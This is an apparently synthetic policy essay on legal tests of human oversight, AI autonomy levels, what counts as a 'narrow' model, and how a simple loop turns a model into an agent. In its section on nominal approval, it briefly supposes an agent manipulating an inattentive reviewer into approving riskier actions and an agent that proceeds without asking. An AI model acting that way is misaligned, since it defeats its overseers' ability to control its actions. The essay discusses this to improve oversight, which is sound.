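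The recent disputes have mostly concerned the system's name. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla's marketing was misleading in its use of the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the department reduced the penalties and gave Tesla 60 days to act.

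Tesla changed its wording by February 17, 2026, and kept its licenses. It also sued, arguing that the ruling unfairly portrays it as a fraud (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). In October it renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, after Germany called the old name misleading. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that the change was meant to help Tesla secure European approval. The American name is still "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026).

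California's case relied on the Level 2 classification rather than challenging it, because Tesla's names for the system suggested a car that could drive itself even though the system needed the driver's constant attention. Tesla has therefore made concessions on the name but kept the classification that determines its duties.

Independent testing of the system also leads to disputes. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla pressed the Dutch vehicle regulator to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. A regulator that tests capability has to settle how much testing is enough, often with a company that would prefer less.

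### "Solely" automated decisions in EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, but it must provide safeguards, which normally include the chance to have a human intervene.

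Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but under guidance that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a company cannot escape it by fabricating human involvement. A lender could not, for example, avoid the rule by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal its software produces. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

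Splitting the process between two companies is a subtler way around the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information. It argued that it merely supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

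The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had indicated that lenders almost always refuse applicants with poor scores. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have been entitled to an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how the agency calculated the score.

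The ruling shifts attention from whether a person was present to how much the score influenced them. This makes the rule harder to evade but harder to apply. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The bank may be following the score blindly, or its staff may be examining each file and finding that low scorers are bad risks. To tell which, an inspector would have to know what else the staff looked at and whether it ever changed their minds. The court did not say what proportion of agreement would be enough.

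Dutch judges faced a similar problem in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that, on the evidence Uber offered, the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR to clarify when companies may use solely automated decisions, including for contracts where a human could have made the decision. The proposal kept the word "solely". The UK, which had kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, defined the term in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under that Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. "Meaningful" is vague,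 but a decision now clearly counts as solely automated if the only human involved is a clerk who confirms everything.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool". Such an employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decision-making. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, limits that phrase to three situations:

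- The employer relies solely on the tool's score, category, ranking or similar output.
- The employer uses that output with other criteria, and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

Suppose an employer gives a résumé score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and a writing test 30%. The tool that produces the score is covered. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the others to 35% each, the tool is no longer covered, although the software is the same and may reject many of the same people. Most recruiters don't write down weights, so an inspector might have nothing to check except the recruiter's account of how they decided.

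The rule is harder to escape at the screening stage. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, explains that the law applies to screening at any point in the process, so an employer cannot avoid it just because a manager makes the final choice. But an employer can still say that recruiters consider the whole application at each stage. The guide also makes the employer responsible for the audit, even though the vendor usually knows much more about how the tool works.

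Complaints are a weak check on these claims because the department asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool, and candidates whose employers gave no notice are the least likely to know either.

### What the missing audits mean

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students searched in October and November 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

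| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. These figures are not enough to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit online may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have hidden the audit deep in its website. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding an audit it has paid for. A missing notice is even less informative, because employers may send notices by email or post. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

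The sample also limits what one can infer about employers in general. It consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell University graduates. The researchers also added employers they had found in an earlier search for audits, which may have made audits look more common than they were.

Employers' explanations suggest that the definition mattered. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. One employer in the study published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. These explanations don't show whether the employers were right, because nobody checked how they used their tools.

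The published audits were mostly favorable. They reported impact ratios, which divide a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below it. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market do worse, and that some clients had paid for audits and declined to publish them. The employers that published no audit may therefore be the ones that most needed checking.

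*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published by early November 2024, more than the earlier search had found, but these came from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. It remains unclear how many of them the law covers, because not all such software ranks or scores people, and not every company gives the scores enough weight for the law to apply.

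The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The city seems to have missed violations that were visible in public documents, but these figures don't show how many employers wrongly decided they were exempt.

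The department has agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which could provide evidence of how much a recruiter relies on a score. It may also be more prepared to act, as WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a general shift toward more aggressive enforcement by the department, with more money and staff.

Any exemption that companies can grant themselves would still be hard to check. If New York required every employer that uses scoring software to register it and briefly explain why the law does or doesn't apply, inspectors could at least choose exemption claims to examine. Aguirre's safe harbor avoids the worst of this problem because developers must file a safety case to claim it.

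### Five roles for an agent's user

The driving and hiring laws each draw one line, whereas *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, based on the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement.

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
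| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, and stops only for obstacles or consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent never needs the user, who can only watch and use an emergency off-switch |

On this account, a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Autonomy is also separate from agency, which Feng and colleagues define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools, so an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. Legislators who based a rule on autonomy alone would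 treat that agent as more worrying than one that can empty a bank account after a single click.

To get an "autonomy certificate" under the proposal, a developer would give an independent body a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. Each certificate would apply to a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment.

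Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". A tester first runs the agent alone and rates it at Level 5 if it completes enough of its tasks. If it fails, the tester repeats the tasks with approvals available, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The level depends on the least help the agent needed to succeed. They suggest that inspecting an agent's code can give a preliminary estimate with less work, but this misses how the agent and its user interact.

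This procedure can give an agent a low autonomy level because it is incompetent, not because it defers to people, which would matter if a certificate brought lighter duties. If an agent never asks permission, often breaks things, and succeeds only when a person helps with every stage, the test could place it at Level 1 or 2, even though in use it would carry on without asking anybody. A regulator would need a separate test in which the user is absent or says no, to see whether the agent stops.

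### One coding agent with three approval settings

An online shop might ask a coding agent to fix a fault in its refund software. The agent would read and edit the code, run tests and release the new version to customers. With the same model, tools and task, the shop could require approval for every step, a single approval for the finished task before release, or no approval. The laws above don't regulate coding agents, but their tests can be applied to this example.

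| Test | Every step | Once per task | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Low autonomy, although the user's role looks like an approver's | Approver | Observer, if the user has no control except an off-switch |
| UK Act: does anyone monitor, ready to intervene at once? | Yes, if the user is watching | Not until the agent stops for approval | No |
| GDPR: is the decision to release solely automated? | No, if the user's review is real | No, if the user's review is real | Yes |
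| Local Law 144: does the agent's output outweigh every other factor? | Depends on how the user decides | Depends on how the user decides | Yes |

An agent that needs approval for every step is hard to place on the five-level scale because the scale combines who plans the work with how often the agent stops. This agent makes the plan, as at Level 4, but stops more often than a Level 3 agent might.

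How well approval once per task works depends on what the agent can do before it stops. If an agent fixing code works on a copy, the user can reject the fix and lose nothing. If it can change the live customer database while testing, a rejection may come too late. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. They recommend "write staging", which would hold the agent's changes as drafts until a person accepts them.

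It also matters who decides when the agent stops. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which always stops the work at a fixed point, from escalation, in which the agent asks for help when it judges that it should. Escalation saves the user's time, but it relies on the agent to recognise its own mistakes. A checkpoint suits a legal test better because an inspector can confirm that it exists and that the agent cannot skip it.

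None of these settings determines how much control the user has. Suppose the agent proposes 300 steps a day. Approving them at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes, but reviewing them properly, at two minutes each, would take ten hours, so the user will probably start clicking "approve" without reading. A colleague who approves only once per task, but spends an hour reading the changes and running the tests, may prevent more mistakes. A statute that counted approvals would still treat the step-by-step arrangement more lightly.

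### When approval is only nominal

A person who approves everything can satisfy many formal tests of human involvement, because someone is present, the software waits for them, and a log records their consent. Feng and colleagues treat this rubber-stamping as an open problem, and add that a badly behaved agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. They also note that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as one that needs none.

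Nominal review can also move blame onto someone who had little power to prevent the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If human approval lowers a company's liability, the company has a reason to hire such people, and it spends least on reviewers who approve quickly.

An inspector can look for several signs that a review is real:

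- **Power to refuse.** The reviewer can reject or change an action before it takes effect, and doesn't suffer for doing so. A reviewer with an hourly quota of approvals has this power only on paper.
- **Information and skill.** The reviewer sees what the agent will change, and knows enough to judge it. A summary written by the agent is not enough, because it may leave out the problem.
- **Time.** The hours available are plausible for the amount of material. Logs can show that a reviewer approved 400 lines of code in six seconds.
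- **Independent judgment.** On a sample of cases, the reviewer decides before seeing the agent's recommendation, so the inspector can compare the two.

The share of actions a reviewer rejects can mislead as a measure of human involvement, though it is easy to calculate. A reviewer who approves 995 of 1,000 actions may be careless, or the agent may have made only five mistakes. A company that knew regulators wanted more rejections could also have its reviewers reject harmless actions.

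Planting errors would be more informative. Airport security systems sometimes insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice. A regulator could have a company mix 40 harmful but safely contained proposals into a month of the agent's work. If two reviewers each approve 99% of the ordinary proposals, but one catches 36 of the planted ones and the other catches two, only the first is exercising some control.

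The planted errors would have to resemble the mistakes agents really make, including subtle ones, or reviewers could learn to spot only the plants. The regulator should therefore choose the errors, keep them secret and change them often. It would also have to test reviewers under their normal workload, because someone who catches every error with a light workload may miss most of them on the 250th approval of the day.

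## What makes a system narrow

A system can qualify for lighter treatment by being closely supervised or by being narrow, meaning restricted to a small, fixed range of tasks. To check narrowness, an inspector could list the system's tasks, but would first have to decide whether to list what the provider says the product is for, what the developer trained it to do, what it can do, or what it lets users ask for.

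### Four meanings of "narrow"

Suppose a software firm licenses a general language model and sells it only as a tool for sorting invoices. A customer uploads an invoice, and the product files it under one of twelve headings, such as travel or rent. This product is narrow in two senses and broad in two others.

| Meaning | A system is narrow if | Where an inspector would look | Invoice sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
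| Stated purpose | its provider offers it for only a few tasks | Instructions, contracts, advertising | Narrow |
| Training | its developer designed and trained it for only those tasks | Training data and records | Broad |
| Capability | it can do only a few tasks competently | Test results | Broad |
| Interface | users can request only a few tasks | The product itself | Narrow |

A system's stated purpose is the criterion for narrowness that a firm can control most easily, and it depends on how one describes the product. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. The model sounds general if its purpose is "social media" and highly specific if its purpose is "next-token prediction" (guessing the next fragment of text), although the second description fits any chatbot. Counting uses does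 not help much either, because a basic encryption program has more uses than the translator.

A developer cannot redescribe a model's training so easily. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) separates AI models by how developers build them. To build a task-specific model, the developer starts with a task and examples with known answers, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. To build a general-purpose model, the developer trains it to fill in missing pieces of a huge body of text or other data, with no particular use in mind. If the invoice firm trained its licensed model further on 50,000 labeled invoices, Wang and colleagues would still call it general-purpose, because it would still rely on what it learned from the original text.

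Capability is a matter of degree. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for classifying agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized an earlier scheme for recognizing only "narrow" and "general" systems. They proposed five levels, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. A statute could set its limit at one of these levels, but it would also have to define what counts as one task.

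*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* favours counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, which is a test of the interface. An inspector can check this by using the product. But the firm could make the invoice sorter broad in an afternoon by adding a text box for questions. Even the original version might give users access to some of the model's other abilities, because the restricted interface doesn't make the model itself any narrower. A user could slowly and unreliably get answers to yes-or-no questions by typing each one into a fake invoice, with an instruction to file it under "travel" for yes and "rent" for no.

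Draft laws often combine these meanings. The Future of Life Institute's model bill excludes models designed and deployed exclusively for one task, so the invoice sorter would meet the deployment condition but probably fail the design condition. Aguirre requires both narrow training and a limited range of tasks. The EU AI Act's exemption for systems that perform a "narrow procedural task" depends on the system's purpose, so the invoice sorter's hidden breadth would not by itself disqualify it.

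### The EU's general-purpose models

The EU AI Act also defines the opposite of a narrow model. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many other systems or applications. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so the model inside the invoice sorter remains general-purpose even if its maker sells it only for invoices. The definition exempts models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

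Providers of these models have to document them, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They need to know whether they are covered, but the Act doesn't explain how much generality is significant. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on July 18, 2025, call it infeasible to list the tasks that a general-purpose model must perform. They offer an "indicative criterion" instead, which a model meets if both of these are true:

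- Its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations.
- It can generate language, as text or audio, or can produce images or video from text. Computer code counts as text.

The amount of computing used in training reflects both a model's size and the amount of its training data, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with a billion parameters would therefore reach 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The billion comes from recital 98 of the Act, which treats models of at least that size as having significant generality if they are trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. The Commission added the condition about language because it considers language the most versatile kind of output, one that a model can use to communicate,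 store knowledge and reason.

The Commission's consultation draft set a lower threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission explains that academics and nonprofits had trained its examples of models below 10^23 only for research, so the examples were poor guides to what the Act should cover. The threshold was still 10^23 in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update by another law firm.

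The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality, and a model that misses it can still be general-purpose if it has enough. The Commission illustrates this with models that took 10^24 operations to train, ten times the threshold, and remain narrow:

- Models for transcribing speech, reading text aloud or composing songs from lyrics meet the criterion, because they generate language. They are still not general-purpose if they can do nothing else competently.
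- A model for sound effects can produce speech, but the speech is too poor to hold together over a short conversation. It is not general-purpose if sound effects are all it does well.
- Models for playing chess or forecasting the weather do not meet the criterion at all, because they generate neither language nor images.

The Commission also counts a model that sharpens images as meeting the criterion, although the criterion mentions only images made from text and such a model starts from an image. The mistake does not change the result, since the model is too narrow to qualify anyway.

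These examples show that capability decides the hard cases. Each describes a model that its developer trained "specifically" for one task, but the model qualifies for an exception only if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. A company that wants an exception therefore has to show what its model cannot do. The criterion itself is easy to check, but applying the exceptions requires answering the vague question that the criterion was supposed to replace.

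The Commission says it may use benchmarks in the future. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) suggests one approach. The study was written for the Commission's research service but does not represent the Commission's position. Under its proposal, testers would score a model in four areas, including comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and combine the results into a single measure of generality. That measure would be closer to the Act's criterion than a count of operations, though someone would still have to choose a passing score.

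Wang and colleagues doubt that generality is a good target for regulation. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and debug software, and these uses share few risks. A rule about the model therefore has to rely on technical features such as size and compute, which are easy to measure but are poor measures of any particular harm. Wang and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" and would mostly regulate uses instead.

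This is a stronger objection to safety rules than to the EU's basic duties. Firms that build a hiring tool or a tutoring program on someone else's model need to know how the model works, and only its maker has that information. The model's breadth is the reason for the duty to share it, since many firms depend on it. The EU can then judge the hiring tool itself by its intended purpose, so in effect it judges models by what they can do and systems by what they are for.

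### Intended use in medical device law

Medical device regulators have much more experience sorting products by purpose. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a product is a medical device largely by its intended use. For example, a wristband that its maker sells to detect an irregular heartbeat is a medical device, but the same hardware sold to count steps is a consumer gadget.

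The FDA can look beyond the maker's description of a product's intended use. Under its regulation, reproduced in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, the term refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the label. The FDA infers that intent from evidence, whatever the company privately had in mind. This can include labels, advertising and spoken statements, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Intended use can also change after the first sale, and a distributor who sells the product for a new use has to supply labeling for it.

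When the FDA last revised this regulation, one commenter argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence. The agency replied in the Federal Register (2021) that the statute does not limit evidence in this way. It quoted the four dissenting justices in a 2000 Supreme Court case, who had pointed out that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed". The majority in that case left the question open.

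Design is useful evidence because a company can rewrite a label much more cheaply than it can rebuild a product. The law firm Sidley's analysis, *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), quotes the FDA's explanation that a product's characteristics may help show whether its maker intends it to affect the body. Under the EU AI Act, intended purpose depends instead on what the provider writes and says.

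The difficulty comes with off-label use, when people use an approved product for something its label doesn't mention. Suppose the FDA clears software for finding strokes in brain scans, and hospitals start using it to look for tumors. The maker knows but doesn't encourage it. Under the regulation, the maker's knowledge is not enough on its own to make tumor detection an intended use. The software's legal category stays the same, even though it may be much worse at finding tumors and the FDA may never have seen evidence of how well it finds them.

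The maker's knowledge can still count alongside other evidence. Sidley's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations* (2021) argues that this makes the law less clear, because knowledge is relevant but not sufficient. A company that learns of off-label use can't easily tell how much more evidence would put it in breach. But a stricter rule could make the maker responsible for decisions doctors make without consulting it, and a looser one would let the maker profit from a use it had secretly designed for.

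This gap is tolerable in medicine partly because a doctor usually decides how the product is used on a patient. Doctors are trained and risk a lawsuit or their license if they use a product recklessly. The stroke software is also unlikely to be used for anything far from reading scans. Neither safeguard applies to a general language model, which anyone can use for almost anything. A purpose test is therefore weakest for general models, whose purpose is also the easiest to misstate.

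Legislators could still borrow the FDA's use of design as evidence of intent. If the invoice sorter had a text box where users could ask any question, a regulator could infer that the firm intended it to do more than sort invoices. But the model's breadth would be poor evidence of the firm's intentions, because the firm may have licensed a general model only as the cheapest way to sort invoices well. The firm might be happy to remove the model's other abilities if it knew how.

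### Making narrow models from general ones

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) note in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best systems in any domain are now general ones, and that developers who want a specialized model typically start from a general one and train it further. A law that reserved lighter rules for narrowly trained models would therefore exclude many products that look narrow to their customers.

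One alternative is to train a model from scratch on only the desired task. To see when this works, the researchers trained small networks to determine whether certain positions in a string of ones and zeros held an odd or even number of ones. Four simple tasks each depended on four positions, while a fifth, harder task depended on all 16 of those positions.

Of 40 networks trained on an equal mixture of the five tasks, 27 learned the hard one within 2 billion examples. None of 40 networks trained only on the hard task learned it. The simple tasks probably help because a network that can already tell odd from even in each group of four only has to combine four answers, whereas a network without that practice has to work out all 16 positions together.

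If real skills depend on each other in this way, a developer might need broad training to get a model that is good at one narrow thing. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is contrived and that narrow training works well in many domains. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

The other route is to start with a broad model and remove the parts its intended tasks don't require. The researchers trained small networks on two families of tasks, then tried to keep one family and delete the other by pruning, which means removing the neurons (the network's basic computing units) that matter least to the wanted tasks. The two families often shared neurons. Even when the researchers pruned as heavily as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted one. The skills were more entangled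 in some networks than in others, even though all had learned the same tasks.

A different method worked better on these toy networks. Before pruning, the researchers trained the networks further on the wanted task with a penalty for using many groups of parameters, which pushed the unneeded groups toward zero. Afterwards, they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

They then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, into a specialist in the programming language Python. Pruning the model and retraining it on Python took much less data than training a new model of the same size, either from scratch or by having it imitate a larger one. But after retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons that a developer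 could extract.

For a regulator, the main gap is that Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, so their experiment does not show whether the models had forgotten chemistry or French. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that their pruning method was simple and a better one might separate skills more cleanly. A developer can thus make a model smaller and keep it good at one task without necessarily making it narrower.

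They also raise a more basic uncertainty about whether a general model's intelligence is a large collection of separate skills or a single method that the model applies to everything. In the first case, developers should in principle be able to extract the few skills they want. In the second, a system as strong as the best general models might have to be general too. Aguirre's proposal that companies build powerful narrow tools instead of general systems depends partly on which is true.

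### AlphaFold, a robotaxi and a virology model

AlphaFold comes close to being narrow in all four senses. DeepMind trained it on proteins to predict their structures, and users can't ask it to write an email. But its classification depends on how finely one divides tasks. Predicting the shape of one protein and how two proteins fit together might be one task or two. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also counts AI as general-purpose if it performs many sufficiently distinct tasks within one domain, and gives structural biology as its example. The next edition classed AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. Under the Commission's criterion, however, AlphaFold is probably not general-purpose because it doesn't generate language.

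A robotaxi has a single purpose, and its passengers can ask only for a ride. But driving through a city takes broad knowledge of the world. The car has to recognize an ambulance, a police officer's hand signals and a ball that a child may be about to chase, so driving could be described as one task or as thousands.

Narrowness can make a system hard to misuse without making it easy to test. A robotaxi, for example, can't help a criminal commit fraud. According to Wang and colleagues, a task-specific system is also easier to evaluate, because testers can define the inputs it will receive and compare its answers with known correct ones. That works much better for a program that scores loan applications on twenty numbers than for a car, because nobody can list everything that might appear on a street. It would therefore be a mistake for a law to exempt robotaxis from safety testing because they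 are narrow, which is presumably why Aguirre would leave self-driving cars under vehicle regulation.

An expert virology model has the opposite problem, because its narrowness may concentrate its ability in a dangerous subject. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar case, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's description, such as a stretch of its sequence or the function it should have, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version.

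Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call this judgment subjective and cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much risk in practice. Even if they are right about the danger, the EU's rules on systemic risk probably don't apply to ESM3. Those rules address the risk of helping someone make a biological weapon, but they exclude models that are too narrow to be general-purpose, however dangerous those models are.

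The Act's text is ambiguous about whether ESM3 is general. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, which is enough to suggest significant generality under recital 98, and an annex on systemic risk mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. However, the Act doesn't specify whether breadth within a single science is enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest that ESM3 is narrow, because it doesn't generate human language and because models of "physical systems" are among the Commission's examples of narrow models. The Commission could still classify ESM3 as general under its exception for models that don't meet the criterion but are general anyway.

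A chatbot further trained on virology would instead count as general-purpose, because it generates language and is probably built on a model trained with far more than 10^23 operations. Two tools that are equally helpful to a would-be attacker could therefore be classified differently because only one of them can hold a conversation.

### Matching the meaning to the aim

None of the four meanings is best for every law, because each deals with a different problem.

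| Aim of the law | Meaning that fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure a product does its advertised job well | Stated purpose | Users may put it to other uses |
| Inform firms that build on someone else's model | Capability, estimated from computing and type of output | Misses broad models that took little computing |
| Make a system's behavior easier to test | Training | Excludes most products built on general models, and doesn't help much in an open environment |
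| Limit what customers can do with an online service | Interface | The provider can change it quickly |
| Prevent catastrophic misuse | Capability in particular dangerous subjects | Requires difficult tests |

Stated purpose is a reasonable basis for rules about hiring software or X-ray readers, where the main worry is that the product does its job badly, but a poor one for relief from liability for catastrophes. The invoice firm's customers might do no harm for years, but a thief who copied the model would not be bound by the purpose stated in the contract.

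Breadth is also the wrong measure of the risk of catastrophic misuse, as ESM3 illustrates. A legislature that wants to prevent biological attacks should name the dangerous abilities and regulate any model that has them, whether narrow or general. Aguirre already suggests a higher tier for an expert virology system. His safe harbor for narrow systems could also exclude models with the named abilities.

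For other systems, much depends on who controls the model. If a company runs the model on its own computers, customers can reach it only through the interface. A regulator could then accept a narrow interface as grounds for lighter duties, provided the company secured the model and reported any change to the interface. If the company lets people download the model, they can bypass the interface and use all of the model's capabilities, so the system should count as narrow only if those capabilities are narrow. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes regulators can draw a lasting boundary around a system when it goes into use. That assumption is safer for a company-run service with twelve possible answers than for a model that anyone can download and modify.

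Under this approach, the invoice firm could qualify for lighter treatment for its online sorter, but the company that trained the underlying model could not qualify on the basis of the sorter's narrowness, because it licenses the same model to other firms for other purposes.

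## How a tool is turned into an agent

A company can limit a broad model to narrow uses by putting a restricted interface in front of it. Keeping a capable model passive is harder, because the software that turns it into an agent is short, free and separate from the model. Anyone who can send the model text and read its replies can add that software without the developer's help.

### The agent loop

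A language model produces some text and then stops. To build an agent, a programmer writes a loop around it, which in outline looks like this:

```
history = instructions + goal
repeat up to 50 times:
    reply   = model(history)
    command = the command named in reply
    if command is "submit": stop
    result  = run(command)
    history = history + reply + result
```

Suppose an online shop's refund program adds a $10 handling fee instead of subtracting it, so a customer who returns a $100 item gets $110. The goal is to fix the error.

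| Step | Command named in the model's reply | Result the program adds to the history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `cat refund.py` (show the file) | `refund = price + fee` |
| 2 | `sed -i 's/+/-/' refund.py` (change the plus to a minus) | Nothing, because the command worked |
| 3 | `python test_refund.py` (run the test) | `1 passed` |

On the fourth pass the model's reply names "submit", and the loop ends.

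Ordinary software opened the file by running commands that the model had written as text. An employee could have got the same fix from a chat window by copying each command into a terminal and pasting the output back. Most people would call that arrangement a tool, and the employee could have stopped at any command. The loop automates the copying and pasting, so nobody sees the commands unless the programmer adds a step that shows them.

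*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) calls the scaffold a "harness" and states that it must supply at least a memory that lasts from one call to the next and tools that act on the model's surroundings. In the outline above, the history is the memory and the `run` line supplies the tools.

The agent acts on the world only through that `run` line. If the line passes commands to a shell with full access to a computer, the agent can delete files, download programs or send email from any logged-in account. If it accepts only commands on a short list, the same model in the same loop can do much less.

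### An agent in 100 lines

mini-SWE-agent shows how little code a working agent needs. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford wrote it after building SWE-bench, a test that asks AI systems to fix real faults in open-source software. The project page from SWE-agent, the team's earlier and larger program, puts the agent class at 100 lines of Python, with about 100 more for the environment, the connection to the model and the script that starts it. Its only tool is a command shell. In its first version the program did not even use the special interface through which models call tools. As Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, observed, it simply picked the commands out of the model's reply, so it worked with any model that could write text.

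Its developers tested it on SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems that people had checked for fairness. In July 2025 they reported that it solved 65% with the model Claude Sonnet 4, when more elaborate agents were solving about 70%. They later reported over 74% with Gemini 3 Pro. By September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the same scaffold solved 97% with Claude Opus 5, at an average cost of $1.29 and in under ten minutes per problem.

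These scores are now mostly of historical interest. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the best ones pass almost all of it. The scores are also not strictly comparable, since version 2 of the program does use the tool-calling interface, and SWE-bench warns against comparing results across the two versions.

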